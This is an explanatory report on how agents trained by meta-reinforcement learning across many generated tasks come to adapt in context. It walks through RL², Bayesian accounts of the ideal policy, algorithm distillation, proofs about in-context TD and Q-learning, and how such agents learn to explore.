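# In-context adaptation in agents trained on many generated tasks, and whether diverse environments breed agency

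## What it means for an agent to adapt without changing its weights

An agent adapts in context when it uses experience held in its memory to get better at a task, while the weights of its neural network stay fixed. One way to produce such agents is to train them with reinforcement learning (trial and error with numerical reward) on a very large number of automatically generated tasks. Some agents trained this way can enter a new environment, learn part of how it works, and perform better within minutes.

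One example is Wrong Pair Disappears, a task described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023). It takes place in XLand, a simulated 3D world in which the AI company DeepMind trained a system named the Adaptive Agent. The agent has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. Two rules that the agent can't see govern the objects lying around. One creates the cube when the right objects come together in the right way, and the other destroys objects that the agent needs. The terrain has drops that the agent can go down but not back up, and its camera shows only what lies in front of it.

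At first the agent tries combinations of objects. Sometimes it triggers the wrong rule, the objects vanish, and the attempt fails. An attempt in XLand lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the agent remembers what happened. Once a combination has produced the cube, the agent gathers those objects more directly on later attempts and gets the cube sooner, even though its weights haven't changed.

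### Policy, weights and memory

An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, whose adjustable numbers are called weights. The environment returns a number called the reward after each step, and the goal of training is to maximize the total. Learning in the ordinary sense means that an algorithm uses these rewards to change the weights, so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

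Memory is a separate store. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as an internal state *z* that the agent updates at every step from its old state, its last action and its new observation:

new *z* = *U*(old *z*, action, observation)

The policy then picks the next action from *z*. The learning algorithm, when it is running, changes the weights more slowly. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) builds its method on this difference in speed. A slow algorithm sets a network's weights over many tasks, and the network's changing internal activity does the fast learning on the current task.

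Memory matters so much here because of partial observability, which means that the agent cannot see everything relevant to its decision. Murphy gives the example of a maze where the view of a door might match several places, each of which might call for a different turn, so the agent needs to remember how it got there. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) show in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that an unfamiliar task is also partially observable, because the agent cannot see which actions lead where or which earn reward. The best policy therefore has to depend on the history of observations, actions and rewards. An agent with frozen weights and no memory cannot improve with experience, because it will respond to the same view with the same probabilities on its fifth attempt as on its first.

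A task is one environment with its own rules, layout and reward. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a racing game, where the actions are steering, speed and braking, the state includes the track and the car's speed, and the reward might be 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise. A task distribution is a range of such tasks together with how often each comes up. Beck and colleagues imagine a robot chef trained across many kitchens, with different layouts and the pots in different cupboards, so that it can quickly find its way around a new one. The new kitchen is a held-out task if the designers kept it out of training and used it only for testing. Training an agent across many tasks and rewarding it for learning quickly within each one is called meta-reinforcement learning.

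Papers also disagree on the meanings of "episode" and "trial". Duan and colleagues call a single attempt an "episode" and a series of attempts at one task a "trial". Beck and colleagues do the same, but also call the series a "lifetime". DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team reverses the two terms to match the use of "trial" in research on human behaviour. Both Duan's and DeepMind's agents keep their memory for as long as the task stays the same, but only Duan's lose it between what their developers call trials. This report uses DeepMind's terms from here on, so a trial is one attempt, and an episode is a series of trials at the same task, with memory kept between trials and wiped at the end of the episode.

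### Generalising, adapting and retraining

When an agent does well on something new, people often say it has "learned" or "generalised", but those words refer to at least three different achievements.

Zero-shot generalisation is performance on an unseen task at the first attempt. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk and colleagues (2021) define the problem using two sets of tasks. The agent trains on one set, and its score is its expected reward on the other, with no further training. In-context adaptation is a rise in that score as the agent builds up experience of the task in memory. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, call this rise "in-context improvement" and stress that it needs only the computation a network ordinarily uses to pick an action. Learning by changing weights needs an extra computation,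 which takes more compute, to work out how to change each weight.

The invented scores below, from 0 to 1, show how each would look on one held-out task. The weights stay frozen within every row. The third and fourth rows show the same agent before and after extra training on this task.

| Agent | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 | Trial 1 of a new episode, memory wiped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
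| Generalises at once | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Adapts in context | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Learns only through its weights, before extra training | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Same agent, after extra training | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Only the adapting agent's score rises across the trials, and only its score falls back when its memory is lost. By the fourth trial it matches the agent that generalises at once, so a test that recorded only a late score would miss the difference between them. The top and bottom rows are also hard to tell apart by their scores, because both are high and flat. They differ in whether the agent had trained on the task, so it matters a great deal whether a "held-out" task was really held out.

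A first-trial score can already include some adaptation, as Kirk and colleagues point out, because a policy with memory can adjust during a single attempt. In Wrong Pair Disappears, an agent might try a useless combination, notice, and find the right one before time runs out. The score can also depend on how many trials remain, which the Adaptive Agent receives as input. An agent with four more trials may do well to use the first one for experiments, and its low first score would then understate what it could have done with only one attempt. For this reason, the Adaptive Agents Team measures zero-shot generalisation in episodes of one trial, and measures adaptation by how the last-trial score changes as episodes include more trials.

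A row of rising scores in the table also doesn't show how the agent improved. Moeini and colleagues report a hypothesis that earlier systems of this type use their experience to identify the training task most like the present one, then act as if they were back in it. That would be environment recognition. Environment learning, in which the agent works out rules it has never met before, would look the same in the table.

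An agent can use memory and weight changes together, and each has drawbacks. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes them for agents built on large language models, whose memory is mostly the text they are given to read, called the context. Experience placed in the context is available on the very next task and requires no training. But the context has limited room, which old and new experience must share, and reading it takes extra computation. Experience written into the weights persists and takes up no room in the context, but writing it there takes more work, and a change that helps with one task can hurt performance on another.

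### Generated tasks and the meanings of "diversity"

This kind of training needs more tasks than any team could design by hand, so designers use procedural generation, which means writing a program that makes tasks from rules and random numbers. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2019) applies this method to 16 simple video games. The program decides the layout of each level, what the objects look like, and where and when they appear. A single number, the seed, fixes all of these choices, so the same seed always produces the same level. Researchers can train an agent on a few hundred seeds and test it on new levels generated from other seeds.

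Kirk and colleagues criticize benchmarks that rely on seeds alone. One seed determines many features of a level at once, so an experimenter can easily choose how many levels an agent sees but has little control over how the levels differ. They recommend adding features that the experimenter can vary one at a time.

The "diversity" of a set of tasks can refer to how many there are, how different they are from one another, or how complex each one is. A million mazes that differ only in wall colour are less varied than ten board games with different rules. Counts can also mislead when designers create tasks by combining parts. The larger pool of XLand tasks has 25 billion members because it combines 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, where a game is a goal plus a set of rules. An agent that sees all 25 billion tasks has still met only 500,000 games. Frequency matters too, since a kind of task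 that rarely comes up adds little to an agent's experience, even if the pool contains many tasks of that kind.

Tasks can differ in several ways. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment called Banyan to vary three of them separately. The agent walks around a grid and combines objects to make a target object, following a recipe it has to discover. A new layout changes where the agent must walk. New objects change what it must pick up, but the order of the steps stays the same. A new recipe structure changes which intermediate products it must make and in what order, so it needs a different plan. Training on a thousand layouts therefore places very different demands on the agent than training on a thousand recipe structures. Complexity is separate from the number of recipes, since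 a deeper recipe in Banyan means a longer chain of steps however many recipes there are.

Surveys of language-model agents make similar distinctions. In *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) separate complexity from diversity, and varied tasks within one environment from varied environments, such as web browsing and programming. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) treats the number of environments and their diversity as complements. Nobody has a single scale for all of these properties. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this problem in a footnote to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, where they say it is unclear whether an environment with the same broad features and random details contains more distinct cases than one that comes in two broadly different versions. They propose holding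 every level of description constant except one, and asking what happens as diversity changes at that level.

### Agency, and what might produce it

Agents like the one in Wrong Pair Disappears raise two questions that are easy to confuse: whether their behaviour is agency, and whether the diversity of their training environments produced it.

A working definition of agency is pursuing goals in a way that adjusts to circumstances. The agent seems to qualify, since it keeps the same goal while dropping methods that fail and keeping those that work. A sceptic could answer that DeepMind's designers supplied the goal, and that a trained routine could produce much the same behaviour by combining things until a reward arrives and then repeating whatever preceded it. Whether such a routine is an alternative to agency or a simple case of it depends on one's account of agency.

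As for diversity, there is an argument that it should push training towards agents of this sort. An agent that will meet the same few situations for ever can get by on fixed responses. If nearly every situation is new, no stock of responses will cover them, and training has reason to favour a network that works out what to do when it gets there. Hubinger and colleagues turn this into a toy model. Training has a budget *P* of "optimisation power", measured in bits, where each bit halves the range of policies still in the running. Building a network that can do *x* bits of optimising for itself, at the moment of acting, uses up *f*(*x*) of the budget. Training spends the rest on tuning fixed responses, spread evenly over *N* situations that each need a completely different policy. The total brought to bear on any one situation is then

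(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

The tuning done in training is divided across *N* situations, while the network's own optimising applies in full to each. So one more bit of optimising at the moment of acting is worthwhile if training uses fewer than *N* bits to produce it. With ten situations that limit is only ten bits, but with a million it allows almost any amount within the training budget. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a parallel in evolution, in the difference between plants and animals with nervous systems.

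The model rests on strong assumptions, above all that no two situations share any part of a good policy, which is false of most generated tasks. It also describes which solutions training would favour, but training does not always find them. Finally, a network that optimises when it acts is not necessarily an agent in any richer sense.

Task diversity also rarely varies alone. The Adaptive Agents Team credits its agent's adaptation equally to a vast and diverse set of tasks, a large memory, and a procedure that picks training tasks of suitable difficulty. The training also counted reward over whole episodes, which by itself gives an agent an incentive to find things out early and use them later. An agent with a good memory and that incentive might learn to experiment even when trained on a fairly narrow range of tasks. It is just as possible that great diversity without them would produce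 only an agent that copes well with new tasks but gets no better at them, as in the flat top row of the table.

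## How training on many tasks turns memory into a learning procedure

The standard way to train an agent that adapts in context dates from 2016, when two groups published nearly the same method. Duan and colleagues, at Berkeley and OpenAI, called theirs RL² because it uses one reinforcement-learning algorithm to produce another. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, at DeepMind, called theirs deep meta-reinforcement learning in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. They extended a 2001 method by Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, who trained a recurrent network (one whose internal activity carries over from each step to the next) on a series of related prediction problems. After enough training, the network could improve at new problems while its weights stayed fixed.

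### The training loop

Training repeats four steps.

1. A program draws a task from the task distribution and blanks the agent's memory.
2. The agent attempts the task. At every step its network receives the current observation, the agent's last action and the reward that followed. In RL² it also receives a flag that marks the end of a trial.
3. When the trial ends the world resets, but the memory carries over into the next trial. The agent makes *n* trials in all.
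4. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the reward summed over all *n* trials, and the program draws new tasks.

Let *p*(*m*) be the frequency of task *m*, *θ* the network's weights, and *R*ₖ the reward that the agent collects in trial *k*. Training then tries to maximize

*J*(*θ*) = Σₘ *p*(*m*) × E[*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ | *m*, *θ*]

where E is an average over everything random in the task and in the agent's choices. Duan and colleagues also discount later rewards slightly.

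This formula has no term for learning, but it includes the rewards of later trials, so anything the agent finds out in the first trial and remembers can raise the total.

The slow algorithm uses the reward to change the weights, as in any reinforcement learning, but the network also receives the reward as an input, so it still has this information after training stops. When Wang and colleagues removed this input and kept the others, performance fell to chance.

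Both groups tested their agents on bandits, which are slot machines whose arms have unknown payout rates. Wang and colleagues trained a small network, with 48 memory units, on 20,000 two-armed machines, with 100 pulls on each. With its weights frozen, the network lost less reward to bad pulls on new machines than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed algorithms, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. These results come from the best five of 100 training settings, so a typical run would have done worse.

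Duan and colleagues found that how RL² compares with the Gittins index depends on the number of pulls. With 50 arms and ten pulls, RL² collected 6.8 payouts on average, against 6.5 for the Gittins index. With 500 pulls it collected 439, against 464 for the Gittins index and 250 for random choice. To find the cause of the gap, they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, and it performed as well as the index. So the network was capable of a better procedure, but the slow algorithm had failed to find it.

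Duan and colleagues saw the same pattern in small random worlds with ten states and five actions. RL² beat the best hand-designed algorithm over ten trials but did worse than it over 100. They suggest that ten trials are too few to estimate such a world properly, and that an agent trained for exactly that many trials learns to stop exploring sooner and use what it already knows.

### Why the best policy is a Bayesian learner

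A theoretical account of what this training aims at comes from Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. Since the agent cannot see which task it is in, it has to go by its history so far, written *h*. Over the course of training, the same history will turn up in episodes from several different tasks, and the share of those episodes that belong to task *m* is

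*p*(*m* | *h*) = *p*(*m*) *P*(*h* | *m*) / Σⱼ *p*(*j*) *P*(*h* | *j*)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given evidence. The prior, or probability before any evidence, is the task distribution. The agent's own choices don't distort these shares, because after a given history it picks each action with the same probability regardless of the task.

Averaged over all the episodes that share the history *h*, the reward still to come is

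Σₘ *p*(*m* | *h*) × E[future reward | *m*, *h*]

A policy that maximizes *J* has to make this as large as possible after every history it can reach, so it has to act as a Bayesian learner would, weighing each possible task by its probability given the evidence. Nobody needs to program Bayes' rule or write down the prior. According to Ortega and colleagues, sampling the training examples already applies the rule, and the network only has to fit the averages.

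A small example shows the rule at work. Suppose there are two types of world, equally common. In the generous type a button pays out with probability 0.8, and in the mean type with probability 0.2. Out of 1,000 training episodes, 500 are of each type, and these are the numbers that remain as payouts come in:

| History | Generous worlds | Mean worlds | Probability of generous type | Chance that the next press pays |
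|---|---|---|---|---|
| No presses yet | 500 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One payout | 400 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Two payouts | 320 | 20 | 16/17, about 0.94 | about 0.76 |

The last column is the average of the two payout rates, weighted by the probability of each type. After one payout it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A network that predicts the next payout as accurately as possible has to produce these numbers, so its prediction will rise from 0.5 to 0.68 to 0.76 while its weights stay the same.

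Each payout multiplies the odds on the generous type by four, and each miss divides them by four. A payout and a miss cancel out in either order, so the memory only has to hold one number, payouts minus misses. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic because it keeps everything relevant to the unknown quantity.

Changing the task distribution changes what the agent should conclude from the same evidence. If only one training world in ten were generous, a single payout would raise the probability of the generous type to 0.31. The distribution can also contain structure the agent can use. Wang and colleagues trained agents on machines where one arm's payout rate was always one minus the other's, so a pull on either arm gave information about both. Standard bandit algorithms are not designed to use this link.

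The prior also limits what the ideal learner can predict. If a button gave a payout on every press, the learner from the example would become sure that it was in a generous world and keep predicting 0.8, because no world in its training had a higher payout rate. If training had instead included every payout rate from 0 to 1 equally often, the ideal prediction would be (payouts + 1) / (presses + 2). For the same button, this is 0.67 after one press and 0.75 after two, and it approaches 1 as the presses continue. The first learner recognises one of two familiar environments, while the second estimates a rate that it may never have met before. Both use the same rule, so the Bayesian account doesn't by itself settle whether an agent is doing environment recognition or environment learning.

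The account describes the best possible policy, and actual networks may fall short of it. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) gives two conditions for a good approximation: the network must be expressive enough, and training must be able to find the global optimum. The 50-armed bandits are an example of the second condition failing.

### How close trained networks come to the ideal

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks simple enough to have a known ideal solution. Ten were prediction tasks, such as forecasting the next flip of a biased coin or the next draw from a bell curve with an unknown centre. The other four were two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the hidden quantities changed between episodes.

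The researchers first compared behaviour. On the prediction tasks, they gave the network and the Bayesian solution the same observations and measured the gap between their predicted probabilities. On the bandits, they compared rewards, because different policies can be equally good. After training, the two were almost indistinguishable on both kinds of task.

Similar behaviour can come from different inner workings, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' memories. For a bandit, the Bayesian agent keeps a small set of numbers for each arm, such as its wins and losses. They trained a separate network to translate the trained agent's memory into those numbers. When they gave the translation to the Bayesian agent, its output very closely matched the trained agent's. Translating in the other direction worked less well, probably because the trained network stores more information than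 it needs. For example, the coin flips heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the Bayesian agent in the same state but may leave the network in two different ones, so a translator can't tell from the Bayesian state which network state to produce.

On the bandits, even the memories of untrained networks translated well, perhaps because a large random network ends up in a distinct state after almost any history. A match between memories is therefore weak evidence unless the outputs match too. The result also depends on training reaching the optimum, which is plausible for coin flips but much less so for a 3D world.

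Six years later, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* and got a negative answer. They studied Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, that had learned to name the best arm from a record of pulls and rewards. Earlier theory held that with unlimited data and an expressive enough network, such a model would do posterior sampling. That means acting as if it drew one possible world at random, according to its current beliefs, and then picked the best arm for that world. Thompson sampling, the classic example, is a Bayesian strategy, but in general not the reward-maximizing one that RL² aims for.

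Chen and colleagues derived two conditions that any posterior sampler of this kind must meet. It must respond identically to records with the same sufficient statistics, and its action probabilities must not drift, on average, as it imagines its own future. The button example shows the reason for the second condition. After one payout, the ideal learner gives the generous type a probability of 0.8. It expects another payout with probability 0.68, which would raise that figure to 16/17, and a miss with probability 0.32, which would lower it to 0.5. The average of the two results, weighted by probability, is still 0.8, because a learner that could predict which way its beliefs would move should already have moved them.

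To test the first condition, the researchers sampled 5,000 bandits and either sorted each record by reward or replaced each arm's rewards with their average plus noise. The basic model failed every test. Two variants also predicted rewards, so they could be tested for drift, and they failed nearly all of their tests. A redesign made the basic model and one variant insensitive to the order of the record, but it didn't fix the other failures. Yet on one type of bandit, a variant that failed these tests earned almost as much reward as real Thompson sampling.

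These failures are statistically beyond doubt, but they may be small, because a test on 5,000 samples can detect a very small bias. The models also learned from examples, whereas RL² agents learn by trial and error. So the study doesn't overturn the earlier one, and Mikulik and colleagues had already suspected that their networks' memories might depend on the order of events. Together, the two studies suggest that the Bayesian ideal is a good guide to how well an adapting agent will do on simple tasks, but a less reliable guide to exactly how it computes its choices.

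### Learning from other agents' histories

The models that Chen and colleagues tested were trained by a second route to in-context adaptation, in which a network learns from records rather than by acting. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) introduced a well-known version. First, many ordinary reinforcement-learning agents each learn a different task from scratch by changing their weights. A program saves everything they do, from the early failures to the later successes. A Transformer then learns to predict each action in these histories from everything before it, including earlier trials.

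The method depends on training the network on whole learning histories. A network trained only to copy fully trained experts would have no examples of improvement. In a learning history the actions get better over time, so an accurate prediction of the next action is, on average, slightly better than the actions before it. On a new task, the network's own attempts fill its context, and it improves on them by continuing the pattern. The resulting procedure worked with sparse rewards and with images as input, and needed less experience than the algorithm that produced the histories.

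Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, point to an experiment in which the network did more than recall old answers. The best arms in the test bandits were the opposite of those in training, yet performance still rose as the context grew. An agent that found the most similar training task and repeated its solution would have picked the wrong arm.

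They find it unsurprising that a network trained to copy a learning algorithm behaves like one, but they think the same result needs explaining in RL², where training optimizes only for good actions or good predictions.

### What the proofs establish

Their own answer covers a simpler problem called policy evaluation, which means estimating how much reward a fixed policy will collect from each state. It doesn't involve choosing actions. A standard method is temporal-difference (TD) learning. After moving from state *s* to state *s′* and receiving reward *r*, it changes its estimate *V* as follows:

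new *V*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) + *α* [*r* + *γV*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)]

Here *α* sets the size of the change and *γ* is the discount on later rewards. Earlier work had found that training a Transformer on many such problems can produce weights with which each layer performs one round of TD updates on the data in its context. Wang, Chandra and Zhang prove that with these weights the estimates approach the true values as the number of layers grows to infinity. They also prove that, in the same limit, the weights are among the global minimizers of the training loss.

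The proofs make strong assumptions. The Transformer is linear, so it lacks a normal part of the attention mechanism, and the second proof also requires every layer to share the same weights. The context lists every state with its expected successor, which an agent in an unfamiliar world would not know. The proofs also show only that a TD-learning network is one of the best solutions, not that training will find it. In an experiment with 30 layers and 20,000 generated tasks, however, training did produce the predicted weights. It did so even when the training algorithm was Monte Carlo estimation, which learns from total rewards, so the network's TD learning was not just copied from the algorithm that trained it.

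*Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same algorithm from a single linear layer that writes intermediate results into its own context. Each written step performs one TD update. The error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step until it reaches a floor that depends on how much experience the context holds, so more steps can't make up for too little data. This version works from an ordinary sampled sequence of states, without the complete list. But the theorem about training assumes that all the sequences come from one task, so it can't explain what training on many tasks contributes.

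*From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, October 2026) gives a proof about choosing actions with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action assuming that the best available action will follow it. In the paper's two-layer Transformer, the first layer compares the possible next actions and the second performs the update. The comparison closely approximates picking the best action, and the approximation improves as a parameter called the temperature is lowered.

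The network learns by imitating the output of a Q-learning teacher. Mo and colleagues prove that if training starts close enough to a correct solution, it converges to one exponentially fast. The worst-case number of steps grows with the fifth power of one over the temperature, so halving the temperature multiplies it by about 32. Among other conditions, the proof requires tasks varied enough that any error in the weights shows up somewhere in the training data. This specifies what task diversity contributes, but only for a network that has most of its parameters fixed, starts near a correct solution and has a teacher to imitate. The proof does not show that reward alone would lead an ordinary network to learn Q-learning, which would be a much stronger result.

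### Where the mechanism breaks

The learned procedure needs enough memory to work. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced their recurrent networks with ones that saw only a fixed number of recent steps, short windows severely reduced performance. A window as long as the episode restored almost all of the lost performance on some tasks, but on others scores levelled off below those of the recurrent network.

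The number of trials in training matters as well. If *n* is 1, gathering information is only worthwhile if it helps within the same trial. Even with more trials, an agent may learn to improve only for as long as training rewarded it for improving. Duan and colleagues trained agents to find a target in small mazes, with two trials per maze. In new mazes, successful runs took 52 steps on average in the first trial and 39 in the second, though some agents forgot where the target was and searched for it again. When the researchers let the agents continue, the next three trials took 43 to 44 steps, so the agents were still using what they had learned but had stopped improving. This limit isn't universal, since networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained on 20 steps still behaved well when run for 30.

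Finally, the tasks may not require any learning. As Ortega and colleagues note, an agent trained in a single maze will learn the route through it. Training on a thousand tasks is no better if the same response suits them all. Suppose the button in the earlier example is the only one available and pressing it carries no penalty. The best policy is to press it every time in both types of world, so training for reward does not favor a network that identifies which type it is in.

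A second button that pays half the time in every world would change that. After one payout, the first button is the better choice, with a 0.68 chance of paying again, but after a long run of misses the second button is better. If a lamp showed which type of world it was, the agent could follow the lamp and would not need memory. Without the lamp, the hardest case is a miss on the first press. The first button's chance of paying is then only 0.32, but pressing it again might still be worthwhile if enough presses remain for the agent to use what it learns.

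## Why agents trained this way explore

An agent explores when it chooses an action for the information it brings, even though another action looks more rewarding at that moment. Designers of reinforcement-learning systems often reward exploration directly, with a bonus for unfamiliar or surprising observations. The RL² objective has no such bonus, but it can still make exploring worthwhile because it counts the reward from every trial.

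### What information is worth

Suppose an agent opens one of two boxes in each trial. The safe box always gives a reward of 0.6. In each episode, the unknown box is equally likely to give 1 on every trial or 0 on every trial.

With one trial, the agent should open the safe box, which gives 0.6, compared with an average of 0.5 for the unknown box. With two trials, it should open the unknown box first. If that box gives 1, the agent opens it again and collects 2 in total. If it gives 0, the agent switches to the safe box and collects 0.6. The average is 1.3, compared with 1.2 for opening the safe box twice. With three trials, the two outcomes are 3 and 1.2, which average 2.1, compared with 1.8 for opening the safe box every time.

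Opening the unknown box loses 0.1 on average in the first trial. In half of all episodes, it then gains 0.4 in every later trial, so the average gain per later trial is 0.2. Over *n* trials, the advantage is 0.2(*n* − 1) − 0.1. An agent that waits until the second of two trials to open the unknown box averages only 1.1, because it has no trial left in which to use what it learns.

| Trials | Safe box every time | Unknown box first | Exploring pays if the share of good unknown boxes is above |
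|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 43% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 33% |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 13% |

If the unknown box instead always gave a reward of 1 during training, the best agent would go straight to it in every trial and need no memory. If a later test included a box that gave a reward of 0, this agent might keep opening it, because nothing in training favoured switching.

Exploration needs hidden variation, meaning differences between tasks that affect how the agent should act and that it can discover only by interacting. It also needs enough trials for the agent to benefit from what it discovers. In a grid-world experiment in *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020), agents trained with little time per task pursued only a small, safe reward.

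These sums compare average payoffs, as standard training does. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* that the ideal agent is therefore indifferent to risk. One of their examples is an agent that values an option at its average payoff minus the payoff's variance. With two trials, such an agent would value exploring at 1.3 − 0.49 = 0.81 and stay with the safe box.

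Information that helps an agent earn later reward also differs from the novelty that a curiosity bonus rewards. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) imagine a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display, or keep the display on and watch random digits and colours. They prove that a standard bonus for rarely seen observations leads the agent to skip the inspection whenever it adds up the bonus over 64 steps or more. Bonuses for surprising observations have the same effect, but some rewards for changes in belief avoid the problem. An agent trained only on task reward would ignore the random display, and would inspect the machine only if knowing about the alarm could help it earn reward.

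### Exploration from reward alone

Wang and colleagues tested whether a network would give up reward for information, using a bandit with eleven arms and only five pulls per episode. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the arm that pays 5. A first pull on the eleventh arm earns 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for any of the others. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once, then used its other four pulls on the arm that pays 5. That strategy earns 20.55 on average, while trying the other arms one by one until one pays 5 earns 11.

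During training, Wang and colleagues added an entropy bonus, which rewards a network for keeping its choices random, and gradually reduced it to zero. The random choices gave the slow algorithm a chance to learn that the eleventh arm was useful. The trained agent pulled that arm deliberately, in the sense that it did so once, at the start, when the information was most useful.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed that this kind of exploration needs three conditions: tasks that last for many trials, a memory that spans trials, and training that gives early actions credit for later reward. To test this, they trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to estimate the value of each action, then removed the conditions one at a time. The two tasks were a three-armed bandit and Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent has to reach a goal without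 falling into holes. In the scores below, 0 matches random choice and 1 matches an agent that knows the answer.

| Condition | Three-armed bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| All three (30 trials per task on average, memory of 1,024 tokens) | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| One trial per task on average | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| No credit for reward in later trials | little change | 0.41 |

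In the bandit task, performance collapsed only with the memory cut to 32 tokens. Reward can't fully separate exploring from using what exploration found, because an agent with no memory would score badly however much it explored. The paths in Frozen Lake are more direct evidence of exploration. Agents spread out over the grid in the early trials and later kept to routes leading to the goal, though some never found it and some wasted their time walking into walls.

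The last row is surprising, because an agent that maximizes reward only in the present trial should have no reason to explore. Rentschler and Roberts conjecture that the network's value estimates vary with its context almost as if they were drawn at random from its beliefs, which would resemble Thompson sampling. A simpler explanation may be that when all three arms look alike at first, an agent that picks whichever seems best will leave an arm after an early miss, and so learn about the others without giving up expected reward. The two boxes would be a stricter test, because there the unknown option looks worse from the start. The training data also matters. It all came from random actions, so although the agents had no bonus for exploring, the researchers had already made sure that the data covered a wide range of choices.

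*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) describes another way reward can lead to exploration. Its objective, ReMax, scores a policy by the best of several tries instead of the sum. Suppose one of two arms pays 1 and the other 0, and the first is the good one with probability 0.75. The best policy always picks the first arm if it has one try, but picks it only 75% of the time if it has two independent tries, because repeating the same choice can't improve the best result. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, an algorithm based on ReMax beat a standard one with an entropy bonus. On the larger game Craftax, it did about as well as a tuned version of the standard one.

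ReMax produces useful randomness while the weights are still changing, which differs from in-context exploration. An agent with memory doesn't need to choose randomly between the two arms. It can try the likelier one first and switch if that fails, so it always finds the payout within two tries.

### Noise, information gathering and hypothesis testing

An agent may explore by acting at random, by taking one action that reveals the information it needs, or by running a series of tests in which each result determines the next test. All three can raise later reward, so a rising score doesn't show which one the agent is using.

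Psychologists use the Horizon Task to separate random choices from information-seeking ones. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes the task in detail. A player chooses between two slot machines whose average payouts are unknown. The first four choices are forced, and the player sees either two results from each machine or three from one and one from the other. The player then gets either one free choice or six. Researchers look mainly at the first free choice, when the player has the same information in both versions but can use what that choice reveals only in the longer game.

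*CogBench* (2024) applies such experiments to language models and counts two kinds of first choice as exploration. If the player has seen both machines equally often, choosing the one with the lower average counts as random exploration. If not, choosing the one seen less often counts as directed exploration. A player might also choose the less familiar machine because it has paid better so far, so the important evidence is whether players choose it more often when six choices remain.

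In data from 1,392 people, Luo and colleagues found that both kinds of exploration did. They also tested whether the random kind was really random or followed patterns too complicated for the usual simple model. Neural networks predicted about 81% of first choices in the short game and 73% in the long one, and the simple model had almost the same gap between games. Adding each player's identity or earlier games narrowed the gap but didn't close it. This suggests that much of the extra variability is noise, although no model can rule out causes missing from its input. Artificial agents can also learn to explore in both ways. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* describes a meta-trained model that discovered random and directed exploration.

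The Horizon Task can't distinguish a single informative action from a sequence of tests. A task that could might have eight objects, one of which opens a door, and a lamp that lights whenever that object is among those placed under it.

- An agent acting at random tries objects one at a time and often repeats failures. It needs eight attempts on average.
- An agent that can read a label naming the right object needs to look only once. If an experimenter removes the label, its advantage disappears.
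- An agent testing hypotheses puts four objects under the lamp, then two from whichever group must contain the right one, then one. It always knows the answer after three tests.

A fixed sweep through the objects looks systematic, since it never repeats a failure and takes 4.5 attempts on average, but the results affect only when it stops. The best way to tell it from a hypothesis tester is to change the result of the first test and see whether the second test changes. The hypothesis tester will choose from a different group of objects, while the sweep will move on to the next object after any failure.

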